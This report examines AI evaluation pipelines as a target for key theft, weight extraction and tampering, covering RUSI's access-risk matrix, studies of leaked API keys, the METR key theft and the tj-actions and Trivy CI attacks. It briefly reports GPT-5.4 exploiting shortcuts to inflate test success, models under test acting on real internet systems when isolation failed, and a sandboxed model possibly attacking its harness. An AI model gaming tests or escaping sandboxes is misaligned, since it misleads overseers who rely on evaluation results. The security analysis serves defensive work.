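# Evaluation pipelines as an attack surface for AI model access and weights

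## What an evaluation pipeline holds and who can reach it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and many also have non-profit groups, specialist firms or government institutes test them. Some of these outsiders rerun the developer's tests to check the results. Others use their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks, in virology for example. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes all three kinds of work.

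An evaluation pipeline consists of the people, accounts, software and machines involved in testing a model, from when the developer issues a key through the storage of the results. The evaluator needs keys, some access to the model and, in rare cases, its weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. An arrangement meant to let an outsider check a developer's safety claims might therefore also give a thief access. How serious that is depends on what the pipeline holds.

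### One test from key to results

A non-profit evaluator that is going to test a model some weeks before its release first signs a contract. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company's unreleased models and all their outputs are confidential. Evaluators often receive more than customers do. OpenAI has given them early versions of a model (checkpoints), versions with fewer safety measures and, in several cases, the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

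Next the developer issues a credential, meaning a key, token or password that gives a person or program access to a service. For a model this is usually an API key, a string of characters that the evaluator's software attaches to each request. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so a thief who copies the key can use the model but does not get a copy of it. That use is still valuable if the model is unreleased and has its safeguards off, and someone other than the thief pays for it. The evaluator METR (2026) could not set a spending limit on a key that was stolen from it. Two practices limit the damage from a stolen key. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one.

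Each copy of a key, whether on a laptop, in a script, or on a rented server, gives an attacker another chance to steal it. The documentation for METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes one way to reduce the number of copies. Test programs send each request to a relay instead of directly to the model's developer. The relay checks a narrowly scoped credential, confirms that the caller may use that group of models, and forwards the request to the right developer. A compromised test run should then leak only its own narrow credential. But the relay can reach models from several developers, so an intruder there would gain far more than from any single run.

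Once an evaluator has access, it runs its tests with software such as METR's *Hawk*, a platform for running tests at scale. A researcher writes a short file naming the tasks and models, and Hawk sets up isolated machines, manages the model keys, streams the logs and loads the results into a database. Hawk runs tests written for Inspect, open-source software from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. Inspect supplies the tools a model may use, the scorers that mark its answers and a viewer for the transcripts. Much of the field uses Inspect. According to AISI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main package. A malicious change to a program like this could expose the keys it handles or alter the scores it gives, possibly at several evaluators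 at once. Software teams also commonly use a continuous integration (CI) service to rebuild and check their code each time it changes, and that service often holds credentials too.

The test questions are also worth stealing, and their theft harms the evaluator. If questions and answers leak, later models may be trained on them and score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of ten governmental members), recommends keeping test questions and answers private to reduce contamination. But the evaluator has to send each question to the developer's servers to get an answer. Where a test needs it, OpenAI offers "zero-data retention", meaning it does not store the data that passes through its servers.

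Tests used to consist mostly of questions and graded replies. Models now use tools and work through tasks over many steps, and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the surrounding software, the "harness", has become part of what the test measures. For these tasks, the evaluator provides a sandbox, an isolated computer in which the model's code and actions run. The test program, Inspect, issues commands from outside the sandbox, so it starts everything that happens inside. AISI says its main concern at present is accidental damage to infrastructure, but it is also considering the possibility that a model in the sandbox attacks the test program. Isolation sometimes fails, and OpenAI (2026) promised to review isolation and credential handling after models under test at two outside evaluators acted on real systems on the internet.

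An evaluation leaves behind a store of logs and results, which is large if evaluators follow good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep every input, output and interaction with the environment, along with the model version, the exact version of the test code and the settings. Others need these records to check or repeat the work, but keeping them means a single database may contain unreleased outputs, private questions, and a list of the prompts that got past the model's safeguards.

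Someone who could edit that database might do more harm than someone who could only read it. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw success rate suggested the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, people who reviewed the runs then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and they lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The published figure depended on those records, so changing them or the scorer could have raised or lowered it. Developers use such figures when deciding whether and how to release a model.

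Besides the weights, an evaluation pipeline can hold a good deal of information about the developer. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. A spy might want that information as much as access to the models.

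### Three levels of access

In most tests, the evaluator has no access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside access is often limited to sending queries and reading replies, and that it depends on the developer's discretion. Some tests need more access than this. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort access into three levels, each combining a depth of access to the model, an amount of background information and a length of time.

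**AL1, or black-box access**, lets the evaluator query the model and see its outputs. This is enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and give basic assurance. Charnock and colleagues think it suits a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how well they choose them. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off).

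**AL2, or grey-box access**, adds a partial view of the internals and some ability to change the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every candidate token a raw score called a logit. If z_i is the logit of token i, the model's probability for that token is p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the logarithm of p_i is the log-probability. An evaluator who can read log-probabilities can see how likely an answer is, while a black-box tester would have to estimate this from many samples. AL2 also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, so it gives a better idea of the worst the model could do. The paper suggests this level for releases with a significant jump in capability.

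**AL3, or white-box access**, lets the evaluator read and change the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. It also provides the gradients, which show how the result would shift if those numbers or the weights changed. With these, an evaluator can look inside the model for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance that don't show in its answers. The paper suggests AL3 for large jumps in capability where the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. The paper also reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private.

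Security risk rises along the same scale. Log-probabilities can reveal architectural details such as a model's internal dimensions, and access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parameters. Charnock and colleagues still call AL2 "clearly within reach", and argue that companies can likely manage the risks with controls that other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts and separation of duties. They argue by analogy and offer no data on how often evaluator access has caused security problems.

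The scale ranks how far an evaluator can see into a model, which is a poor guide to how valuable a stolen key would be. AL1 already includes "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request however harmful, and the ability to switch off the filters around the model. A black-box AL1 key may therefore be more valuable to a criminal who wants help with an attack than an AL2 key to a version that still refuses. Even AL3 does not require giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. A developer can let an evaluator run white-box tools through an interface while keeping the parameters on its own servers, or have the evaluator come on site. For theft, the difference between white-box access and having the weights matters more than anything else about the arrangement, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

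### Three risks, and when one of them is new

An evaluation pipeline faces three main risks. The first is **credential theft**, in which someone takes a key and uses it. The second is **extraction**, which here covers copying a model's weights, working out some of its parameters from its answers (model extraction in the strict sense), and training another model on its outputs so that it acquires similar abilities (distillation). The third is **tampering**, an unauthorised change to the model, the tools that test it, or the results. One can lead to another. For example, a stolen key can supply the outputs for distillation, and a stolen password for the results database allows tampering.

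Even without outside evaluators, AI companies have employees, cloud providers, paying customers and contractors, any of whom can lose a password. Outside testing adds a distinct danger only if the access creates another credential, another copy of the model, or another way to write to the model, its tests or its results. Otherwise, the evaluator brings only the risk that any supplier brings. For example, an evaluator that loses a laptop full of confidential contracts does roughly the same harm as a law firm that loses one.

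The test gives different results for different parts of an evaluation. Giving an evaluator a key to an unreleased model clearly adds another key. Once a model is on sale, distillation through ordinary queries is mostly an existing risk because any customer can attempt it, but giving evaluators log-probabilities that customers never see would make the risk partly new. Sending the weights to an evaluator's machine creates an extra copy, which using white-box tools on the developer's own servers avoids. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it lets an outsider modify a model, but normally produces a separate variant that the developer can delete after the evaluation. It threatens the public only if that variant can affect the version people use.

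### RUSI's map of access and risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has made the most systematic attempt to match kinds of access to kinds of risk. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on consultations and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. In all, 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and civil society took part. Google supported the project. The report covers only closed models and excludes testing by government regulators.

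The paper lists seven risks. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built a model to make a similar one. Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets round the model's safeguards without changing the model. The remaining three are accidental exposure, credential compromise, and access persistence, in which an intruder uses access left open after the agreed period. The paper treats an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the others.

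The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access an evaluator might have contributes to each of these threats. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks an unrated combination.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
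|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Med | Low | – | High | Med | Low | Med | Med |
| Model internals, read | High | Med | – | Med | Med | High | Med | – |
| Model internals, write | Med | – | High | High | High | Med | Med | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Med | – | Med | Med | Med |
| Training data | – | High | Med | Low | Med | High | Med | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Med | Low | Med | Low | High | Med | – |
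| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Med | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Med | Low | Med | Low | Med | Med | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues find some risk in every type of access. They rate write access to model internals the riskiest because it lets someone change the model's behaviour directly. It has four high ratings in their table, twice as many as any other row. They consider queries and evaluation data the least risky. They also warn that stolen credentials and access left in place after it is needed make every other kind of danger worse, and conclude that managing and revoking access is a core protection for every type of test.

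The first of those findings looks firmer than the second. Configuration (the system prompt and similar settings) has no high ratings, so by a simple count of cells it looks milder than either queries or evaluation data. The one high rating for queries concerns jailbreaks, which evaluators of safeguards are there to find. Oddly, the matrix has no rating for credential compromise in the row for environment and scaffolding, although the authors place the API credentials there and list credential compromise among its risks elsewhere in the paper. The authors call their ratings "merely indicative" and expect others to revise them, so these problems don't invalidate the matrix, but it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between a medium and a low.

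The matrix also does not separate new risks from old ones. For instance, it records that an attacker could use queries to distill a model, but not whether the attacker could have done the same through a customer account. The authors acknowledge that the incidents illustrating each risk need not come from evaluations. Their case of credential compromise is the 2025 theft of access tokens from a sales chatbot, and their case of model theft is OpenAI's complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through heavy automated querying. A more relevant case is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared on a public file-sharing network in 2023 after the company had distributed the model to approved outside researchers. The matrix shows where an attack could come from, but not how often evaluators lose keys, leak models or suffer tampering, which requires looking at what has happened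 to the keys, build tools and contractors.

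## How API keys and access tokens leak

Most research on leaked keys deals with accidents. A programmer pastes a key into a program to get it working and later uploads the program to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Anyone who finds the file can use the key. Attackers also steal keys, for example through the compromised build tools tj-actions and Trivy, but accidental leaks are easier to count because the keys are public.

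Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, carried out the first large-scale study of keys leaked on GitHub. They monitored new uploads for almost six months and searched a snapshot covering 13% of open-source repositories (a repository is a project's folder of code, with its history). They found that developers were leaking thousands of new keys a day. Finding the keys took only modest resources, so an attacker could have done it too.

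### How researchers count leaks

The simplest way to find a key is to search for its format. Many companies give their keys a fixed prefix or length, and TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, recognises more than 800 kinds of secret. A scanner misses any format that is not on its list. Wiz, a cloud security company that sells its own scanner, reports in *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* that Perplexity, Groq and Weights & Biases are among the AI services whose keys at least one popular scanner missed. Loose patterns produce false matches. TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub tokens matches 40-character strings, which web pages also use for tracking numbers and file fingerprints. When Demir, Vekaria and colleagues ran it on about 10 million websites for *Keys on Doormats* (2026), it produced 1.9 million apparent GitHub tokens, of which 119 worked.

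A scanner can also test for randomness, since computers usually generate keys at random. The standard measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of the string made up of character i. A string that uses 16 different characters equally often scores 4 bits per character, and a string that repeats one character scores 0. The scanner flags strings that score above a threshold. This can catch keys with no known format, but it can also flag file fingerprints, which look just as random, and it may miss passwords made of ordinary words.

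The best evidence that a key matters is that it works, which a researcher can check by sending the provider a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. This check removes most false alarms but undercounts leaks, because it misses keys that their owners have already cancelled, and many services have no checker. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) estimates that companies would overlook 46% of their critical secrets if they dealt only with those that pass such a check. GitGuardian sells secret scanning and uses its own risk score to decide what is critical. It also estimates that about 10% of working secrets are low-impact, for instance because they only open a test account.

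None of these methods shows whether a program will print a secret when it runs. To find out, researchers trace the secret through the code or run the program with fake credentials. Results vary widely. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that tracing the code turned up 433 "skills" (add-ons for AI agents) that seemed to print a credential, but only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a server's address or a masked preview of the key. By contrast, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which combined scanning with test runs on a different marketplace, reports problems in 520 of 17,022 skills.

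Even a single company's figures can change when it changes its filter. GitGuardian originally counted 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub uploads for 2024. In its 2026 report, it counted 28.65 million for 2025 and called this a 34% increase, which implies about 21.4 million for 2024. The company had since improved its removal of false alarms and reprocessed its data back to 2021. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) rightly calls the original figure a vendor measurement, not a census.

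### Where the keys turn up

GitGuardian found about 1.28 million secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Part of that rise may come from better labelling, because the company added many detectors for AI services during the year. It also found secrets in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian's explanation is plausible, that developers take less care when they think outsiders can't see their code, but the internal repositories presumably belong mostly to its customers and may differ from the public ones in other ways. In 28% of the internal incidents, the secrets appeared only in tools such as Slack, where people paste keys to fix something quickly, and not in code.

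Specialist AI companies leak keys too. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Of those with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz verified. Wiz looked in places that ordinary scanners often skip, including old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, logs of automated builds and employees' personal accounts. One company had leaked a secret despite having no public repositories. This figure of 65% doesn't measure how many keys each company lost or whether anyone misused them, and Wiz has a commercial interest in the subject.

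In the most serious case for model security, Wiz found a token that gave access to about 1,000 of one company's private models on Hugging Face, a site where people publish and store models, data and small apps. Unlike an ordinary API key, such a token may let a thief download the weights.

Wiz's earlier scan of thousands of repositories found that notebooks, which store code together with its output, leaked more secrets than any other type of file. Wiz describes a developer who loaded a key from a separate settings file, as security guides recommend, then printed the settings to check them. The notebook saved the printed key. Of the secrets that affected companies, 56% were in employees' personal repositories, which an employer's scanner may never cover. Wiz did not publish how it chose the repositories, so these figures are hard to generalise.

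A much larger academic study, *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), collected 972,546 public AI apps from Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. It found 3,418 different tokens in the files of 4,846 apps, about 0.5% of the total. Hugging Face already scans uploads with TruffleHog, but the scans had missed many of these tokens. Some were inside container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Developers build new images on top of old ones, so a token left in one image can spread to others. Replicate's staff had left a Hugging Face token in one official image, and the same token appeared in the images of 76 other apps.

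Developers who followed Hugging Face's advice to store secrets separately from their code could still leak them through logs, which anyone could read while a public app was running. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 apps that seemed to write a stored secret to the log. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests around 175 real cases among all 936.

Leaks through container images were common before the current wave of AI apps. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns and Decker (2023) examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the main public library of such images, and others from 8,076 private registries, and found secrets in 8.5% of them. Most of the secrets were private keys, used to prove a server's identity, and only 3,158 were API secrets.

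Secrets can also get into a finished program without appearing in its source code. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys for 14 services on 9,804 websites. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% were in bundles, the combined files that a build tool produces for browsers to download, so a scan of only the original code would probably have missed them. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a far higher count by the security company Intruder, which found about 42,000 tokens in some 5 million web applications. But Intruder looked for 334 types of secret, while Demir and colleagues counted only keys that they had confirmed to work, and only for those 14 services. *LM-Scout* (2025), a study of Android apps that use language models, found a hard-coded key in each of 22 keyboard apps and reports that developers had often copied the practice from a supplier's sample code.

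There is less evidence about CI. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) found 829,580 apparent secrets in 682 software projects, with cloud keys turning up disproportionately in automatically generated files. The paper reports extreme outliers, so the share of projects affected (19.2%) is more informative than the total. GitGuardian has more direct evidence from its analysis of 6,943 machines from which the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected secrets. It found that 59% were CI machines rather than people's own computers.

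### How long a leaked key works

GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. In January 2026, more than 64% of them still worked. The company sometimes shortens this to 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, which is a much stronger claim. When researchers test everything that looks like a key, a far smaller share works:

| Source | What the researchers tested | Share that worked |
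|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys on websites | 18% |
| GitGuardian | 23,000 secrets in unprotected container registries | 15% |
| GitGuardian | 33,185 secrets collected by Shai-Hulud 2 | at least 11% |
| GitGuardian | 24,008 secrets in files that connect AI models to outside tools | 8.8% |

These results are compatible. Many of the apparent keys were never real or had already been cancelled when tested. Those that are valid when first checked tend to stay valid for years, perhaps because their owners don't routinely replace them. Demir and colleagues found that the keys they verified had been on public websites for 12 months on average.

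Owners who are warned about an exposed key often don't cancel it. After Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations, the number of exposed keys on websites fell by half within two weeks, but the number of keys that still worked fell by only about 26%. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use the key. Replacing a key is tedious when it has been copied widely. In the Shai-Hulud 2 data, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, and replacing it could break any program that relied on one of those copies.

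### Why evaluators probably leak keys too

There appears to be no study of how often AI evaluators leak keys. These figures describe developers in general, so applying them to evaluators is an inference, though evaluators' work has many of the same weak points.

An evaluator that compares models from several developers needs a key for each, and often gives them all to one test program. Consultants, who also hold credentials for several clients, may be the most similar group for which anyone has counted leaks. GitGuardian attributed 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks to developers associated with 13 consulting firms. Evaluation tools can also mishandle keys. VARCO Arena, one of the Hugging Face apps that Gu and colleagues list, compares the answers of different models. It wrote its users' OpenAI keys to its log.

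Evaluators also have good scientific reasons to publish notebooks and test logs, but each published log is another place where a key could appear. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 coding benchmarks and found that 80% came without log information, which it treats as a failing. According to UK AISI, the test software Inspect saves its logs by default in a subfolder of the user's working folder. If the working folder is also a public repository, a careless upload could include the logs.

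AI agents make it more likely that keys end up in logs. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent session in which a routine command listed the programs running on a machine, and the list included a key. The key entered the transcript in a form that many scanners would miss. In *Soei* (2026), a study of one developer's work with agents, 16 of 45 sessions contained strings that looked like credentials, though a stricter check found only five distinct tokens. Deleting visible credentials may not be enough, since OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) records that researchers recovered keys and passwords from encrypted reasoning in public logs.

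The theft from METR in March 2026 is the one well-documented case at an evaluator. A METR researcher had put an app on a personal server, and a flaw in the app switched off its login without warning. An attacker found the server, took an API key and used model credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and regularly trigger errors, and because the developer had provided the credits free, so there was no bill to attract attention. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that heavy use that would alarm most companies may look normal at an evaluator.

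### What each defence limits

The stolen METR key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to confidential ones. Least privilege limited the damage. The theft was expensive, but METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. Keys with broad access can do far more damage. The 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 9,720 repositories, 3,496 of them through a single token. Evaluators can apply the same precaution by using a key that works for only one model and one test. Even a key that narrow is worth stealing if the model is unreleased and has its safeguards off.

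A spending cap limits both the bill and the number of outputs a thief can collect for distillation. But an evaluator needs a high cap to run its tests, and a thief who wants only a few answers about making a weapon could get them for almost nothing, without reaching the cap. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

Automatic cancellation limits how long a publicly leaked key works. GitHub scans uploads for keys and can alert the company that issued one, which can then cancel it. According to Wiz, most participating issuers don't cancel keys automatically, because doing so might interrupt a customer's business. Evaluators could accept that risk more easily, since a cancelled key would usually only delay a test. Scanning only catches keys that are in a recognised format and in a place the scanner checks, so it would not have helped METR, whose key never appeared on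 GitHub.

A short-lived token soon expires, even if nobody notices that it has leaked. Instead of storing a key, the test program proves its identity each time it needs access, for example with a signed statement from the cloud service that runs it. The developer checks the statement and issues the token. GitGuardian recommends this approach, but fixed keys remain common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect AI models to outside tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access without sharing a password.

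As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10 evaluators hold 5 keys each, and each of the 50 keys leaks once. The table shows the total time the leaked keys would work if nobody cancelled them.

| When the leak happens | Keys valid for 90 days | Tokens valid for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as each is issued | 108,000 hours | 50 hours |
| At a random point in each one's life, on average | 54,000 hours | 25 hours |

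The one-hour tokens cut the exposure by a factor of 2,160 if the number of leaks is the same under both systems. That may not hold, because continuous testing for 90 days would take 108,000 one-hour tokens in place of the 50 keys. If each token were as likely to leak as each key, the expected exposure would be the same as with the keys. In practice it should be much lower, because people have little reason to paste a token into a notebook when a program fetches a new one every hour. A token in a published log will also usually have expired before anyone reads it.

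Short token lifetimes help much less when the attacker still has access to the machine. In the METR incident, the attacker had set up lasting access to the researcher's server. A program there that could request new tokens might have kept supplying them until METR shut the server down.

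## Compromised build pipelines and security scanners

An attacker can reach a machine that holds credentials through the tools it runs. Continuous integration (CI) services routinely run third-party tools, including security scanners. In March 2025 and March 2026, attackers took over popular CI tools and used them to collect secrets from the projects that ran them.

### Why CI jobs attract thieves

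On GitHub, a file called a workflow holds the instructions for CI. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes how a workflow runs. A change to the code triggers it, and GitHub sends its jobs to a machine called a runner. The runner carries out a series of steps, many of which are GitHub Actions, reusable steps that often come from outsiders. It sends logs back to GitHub and, if its permissions allow, writes results into the project. An evaluator's workflow might test new scoring code on a real model and then publish the code as a package, which would require a model key and a publishing credential.

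All the steps in a job run on the same machine. GitHub issues a temporary token for each job so that its steps can read or change the project, and developers can add other secrets, such as cloud keys. Developers set the token's permissions for a whole workflow or job, so if one step needs to write to the project, every other step in the job can too. *Granite* (2025) proposes setting permissions for each step separately, and tests the idea on workflows from popular public projects. In one job from a project that lists free programming books, GitHub's system gave ten steps write access, while Granite gave it to none.

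An attacker who controls one action can reach credentials that the action never needed. The malicious code also runs automatically whenever someone changes the program. According to GitHub, attackers targeting open-source software have recently focused on stealing secrets, often starting with a workflow. They use the stolen secrets to publish malicious packages and break into more projects.

AI developers run the same risk in their own CI systems. An outside evaluator adds to that risk if it stores another key to an unreleased model in a separate CI system.

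### Version tags and commit hashes

A workflow must specify which version of an action to run. Many workflows name a version tag such as "v4", a label attached to one saved state of the code (a commit). Whoever controls the project can move the label to a different commit. Maintainers often move it to a corrected commit so that every user gets the fix automatically. An attacker who takes control of the project can distribute malware the same way.

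A commit hash is a string that Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, computes from a commit's files and history. Changing one character in any file produces a different hash, so a workflow that specifies a hash gets exactly that code or fails. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) cites GitHub's guidance that using a full hash is the only way to keep an action's code from changing. Organisations can require their projects to use full hashes.

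Tags sometimes move without any attack. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026) describes how, in 2025, version 0.20.4 of Google's go-containerregistry disappeared and came back with extra commits. The project is written in Go, whose package system compares downloads with a recorded fingerprint, so users saw an error and the project had to issue a new version. A GitHub workflow that names a tag makes no such comparison and runs whatever the tag now points to. In August 2025, GitHub introduced "immutable releases", which stop anyone from moving a tag after its release. Projects have to turn the feature on, and it covers only tags that belong to a formal GitHub release.

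### The tj-actions attack

The GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a code change modifies. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami and colleagues), an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that more than 23,000 repositories used the action. On 14 March 2025, an attacker used a stolen token to point the action's tags at a single malicious commit. *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) puts the number of redirected tags at 361.

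Workflows that named one of these tags then ran code that collected secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read on a public project. An alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066*, lists access keys, GitHub tokens, tokens for the package site npm and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. The malicious code was in place on 14 and 15 March, according to *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

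The attack exposed 23,000 repositories, but a repository leaked secrets only if its workflow ran during those two days, named a tag instead of a hash, and had access to secrets. The security company Endor Labs tried to count these cases. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that, of 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, 614 ran it in the relevant period and 218 (about 4% of the 5,416) leaked secrets. Some of the others had named a hash, and some had run the workflow before the tags moved. SecurityWeek reports that most of the leaked secrets were tokens that expired when the workflow finished.

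GitGuardian made a separate count from public logs and got a similar result. It found 276 workflow runs with signs of exploitation, which had exposed 603 secrets. The count may be low because owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, as security advisers recommended. Of the exposed secrets, 77% were GitHub's temporary tokens, which last 24 hours at most. The others included cloud keys, personal GitHub tokens and credentials for cloud.gov, a US government hosting service. Only 1% of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them, but a later test can't show whether someone used a key before its owner cancelled it.

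Gil and colleagues traced the attack to November 2024. A maintainer of SpotBugs, a program that checks Java code for errors, was having trouble with a workflow and put a personal access token into it. On 6 December, the attacker proposed a code change to SpotBugs. The workflow used a setting that can give strangers' proposed changes access to the project's secrets, so the attacker was able to obtain the token.

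The attacker waited until 11 March 2025, then used the token to give a throwaway account access to the main project of SpotBugs, a code-checking tool. That project stored a second maintainer's token, which also worked for reviewdog, a set of code-review tools. The attacker used this second token to redirect a reviewdog tag. Because tj-actions ran reviewdog's code in its own CI, the redirect gave the attacker a token for tj-actions.

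The first target seems to have been agentkit, a project by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets AI agents carry out transactions. The attacker prepared a malicious version of tj-actions just for agentkit. Because the Coinbase workflow ran with full write permissions, the attacker obtained a token that could change agentkit's code. Less than two hours later, the attacker extended the attack to everyone else using tj-actions. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset.

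The investigators couldn't explain why a quiet, targeted attack became conspicuous. GitGuardian notes that printing secrets in logs is a poor way to harvest tokens that soon expire, and suspects that the attacker wanted one particular victim. An evaluator with access to unreleased models could be a similarly attractive target, and an attacker might also start with an obscure tool several steps away from the evaluator.

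### Trivy

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known security flaws. Many projects run it in CI with an action called trivy-action. In late February 2026, attackers used a misconfigured workflow in the Trivy project to steal a powerful access token. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) attributes the theft to an automated bot and says the workflow had the same type of risky setting as the one at SpotBugs. The attackers made the repository private, deleted many past releases and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's add-on for a code editor.

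Aqua Security disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that the attacker kept access through some that still worked. The official vulnerability record, which appears in Debian's *CVE-2026-33634*, says that Aqua replaced the credentials over a few days, so the attacker could have used one that was still valid to copy the new ones. Snyk, another security company, quotes the Trivy team's admission that "attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens."

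On 19 March, the attacker redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all seven tags of setup-trivy, an action that installs the scanner. The attacker also used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. The stolen data could include cloud keys, passwords and access tokens.

Users had little reason to suspect the attack. The malicious code ran alongside the real scanner, so scans seemed to succeed while the code sent secrets off the machine (Microsoft, 2026). The attacker had also copied the original commits' author names, dates and messages. When users began discussing the problem on GitHub, someone, probably the attacker, deleted the discussion, and spam accounts flooded the new one.

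By Aqua's account, the malicious release was available for about three hours, setup-trivy was dangerous for about four and trivy-action for about twelve. The attackers still had access after that. On 22 March, two more malicious versions appeared on Docker Hub, and some of Aqua's internal repositories became public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded the affected images between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. GitGuardian reports that the attackers put the same kind of malware into KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx.

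The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, responded by blocking all the actions from "verified creators" that it had previously allowed. It warned in *Trivy Security Incident* that this might make some projects' builds fail. The foundation had good reason to stop relying on verification for a while, because an attacker can take over a verified account.

Estimates of the damage vary with what people count. The security advisory *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* reports that more than 10,000 workflow files refer to the affected actions, but this again measures exposure. The best public evidence of actual use comes from Sharma's company, StepSecurity, which examined the logs of 767 popular public repositories and found that 45 had run a malicious version in at least one workflow. The malicious step could reach secrets that the developers had added,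 such as cloud credentials, in only 5 of the 45, although every job had GitHub's temporary token.

| Attack | Source | Repositories examined | Ran during the attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions | Endor Labs, in Daily Security Review | 5,416 | 614 repositories | 218 repositories leaked secrets |
| tj-actions | GitGuardian | about 14,000 | 1,104 workflow runs | 276 runs showed signs of exploitation |
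| Trivy | Sharma | 767 | 45 repositories ran a malicious version | 5 repositories had added secrets within reach |

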